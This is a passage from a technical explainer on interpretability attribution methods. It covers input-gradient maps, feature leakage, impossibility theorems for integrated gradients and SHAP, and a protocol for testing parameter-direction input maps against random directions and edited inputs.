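Randomizing the later layers changes δ, but this only multiplies the picture of r by a different number. A similarity test that ignores scale and sign would therefore show no change, even though the map correctly shows what V responds to. The useful test is to randomize or retrain the network and then find v again by the same method. If the new directions give similar maps, the maps probably come from the data or the architecture.

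### Bright pixels in the wrong place

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with larger gradients are more informative. They made two versions of each dataset, one keeping only the pixels with the largest gradients and the other keeping the same number with the smallest. They trained a new network on each version and compared the accuracies. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative whenever less than 40% of the image was kept. Results for simpler networks were mixed. For adversarially trained networks, the pixels with the largest gradients were consistently more informative.

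This test measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, which may not be what the original network used. Shah and colleagues therefore also built a dataset in which they knew which part of each image determined the label. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in either the top or bottom half and a meaningless square pattern in the other. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the pattern almost never changed a prediction. Yet the gradients of standard networks highlighted the pattern as well as the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

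They call this feature leakage, meaning that an image's gradient marks places where the feature appears in other images. They also prove, for a simplified dataset and an infinitely wide network, that the gradient can be equally large everywhere the signal might appear. The gradient is still correct, because adding part of a digit to the other half would change the output, just as uncovering more of the rooster would have.

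Input maps can leak even more, because the map (δ·u)r has the same shape for every image, including images that don't contain the feature. Suppose r = (1, 1), so that V reads two positions, and the input is (0, 4). If δ·u is 1, the map is (1, 1), but the whole response of 4 comes from the second position. Multiplying the map by the input gives (0, 4), which is correct here. But the products also depend on which input value is represented as zero, and they can resemble the input even when the weights are random, so it helps to look at the map both with and without the multiplication.

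### What no attribution method can guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that attribution methods that are complete and linear can be no better than guessing at questions like whether raising a feature would raise the output. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output on some reference inputs. It is linear if, when a function is a sum of parts that each use one input coordinate, each coordinate's attribution depends only on its own part. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

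The reason is easy to see with one input. Compare three functions that all go from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2:

| Function | Slope at x = 2 | Integrated gradient from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x/2 | ½ | 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 |
| 2x up to x = 1, then 3 − x | −1 | 1 |

The integrated gradients attribution is always 1, so it can't show whether the output is rising, flat or falling at x = 2. The property that lets integrated gradients capture an input's effect after the output saturates also makes them insensitive to the local slope. The same is true if the function is a tangent response.

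The theorem concerns the worst case, so the methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of several real datasets and varying one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. Gradients are provably reliable for small enough changes, and this guarantee applies to input maps wherever the response is differentiable, but a change of 10% of a pixel's range is evidently too large.

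Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then running the model many times to answer it. For a parameter direction, one could change a patch of the image in 20 different ways and compute φ_v each time. Each run needs only a Jacobian-vector product, so this is practical for a few patches, though not for every pixel.

### A test protocol

A test of an input map has to check the direction v as well as the map itself. Researchers should divide the examples into two sets and use the first to choose v, its sign, the output to study and the threshold for calling a pixel marked. These choices should then stay fixed, and all the measurements below should use the second set. Otherwise, a search through hundreds of directions will find some that look meaningful by luck.

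The next test is to repeat everything with random directions, because any direction has top examples. If a direction's responses follow a bell curve centred on zero, a small step along it will change the predictions for the 1% of examples with the largest responses about eight times as much as average, measured by the squared response. A direction should exceed that figure before it is called selective. The random directions should change the same layers, have the same rank and produce the same average squared response as the direction being tested. Matching them by length instead would make the test too easy, because most random directions barely affect the output.

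Researchers should also run the same method on the network's starting weights and on a network trained with shuffled labels. Some kernel features in modular addition were present before training, so finding them afterwards was not evidence that the network had learned them.

The next test is to move the weights by different amounts in both directions along v, which shows over what range the tangent response is reliable. Removing a component entirely can also reveal effects that saturation hides. The changes should be largest on examples with large responses and small elsewhere. Levin and colleagues ran a related check on 100 images by finding the small weight change that most raised or lowered the loss. The resulting filter scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with the gradient scores, and 95% of the top 100 filters were the same. The agreement weakened when they allowed larger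 changes.

A final test is to edit the pixels or words that the map marks and recompute φ_v, since the network's output alone would not show whether the edit affected this direction. If the map shows where the feature is, removing the marked region should lower φ_v, and pasting that region into other images should raise φ_v for them. For comparison, the test should also edit connected regions of the same size, regions that an ordinary saliency map marks, and regions marked for a different direction. Realistic replacements are better than grey patches. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* warns that a score may fall simply because the network has never seen such an image.

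The published methods have passed different parts of this protocol:

| Work | Tests passed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lin | Random directions and untrained kernels in modular addition; held-out passages in Gemma | No finite steps along v |
| Chrisman and colleagues | Finite steps mainly changed the matching outputs in toy networks | Real models judged mostly from top examples |
| Matena and Raffel | Finite steps changed top examples 12 to 45 times as much as random ones | Scores cover whole examples, not parts of them |
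| Vigouroux and Sharkey | Removing or swapping components changed the chosen completions and little else | Clearest results are for short memorized phrases |
| Levin and colleagues | Random filters, randomized weights, held-out neighbours and masking | In the many-image test, masks compared only with scattered pixels; v differs for each image |
| Tsilivis and Kempe | Features predicted labels on held-out images | Pictures judged by eye |
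| Radhakrishnan and colleagues | Replacing the marked eye region cut accuracy by 27 points | Map covers the whole output, not one v |
| Satkiewicz and colleagues | Softened maps predicted the effect of replacing patches better than gradients did | Tested only on class scores |

Levin and colleagues come closest to completing the protocol, but their filters are specific to one image and its label. Research on the decomposition methods provides the strongest evidence from changing the weights, but the least testing of which parts of the input a component depends on.
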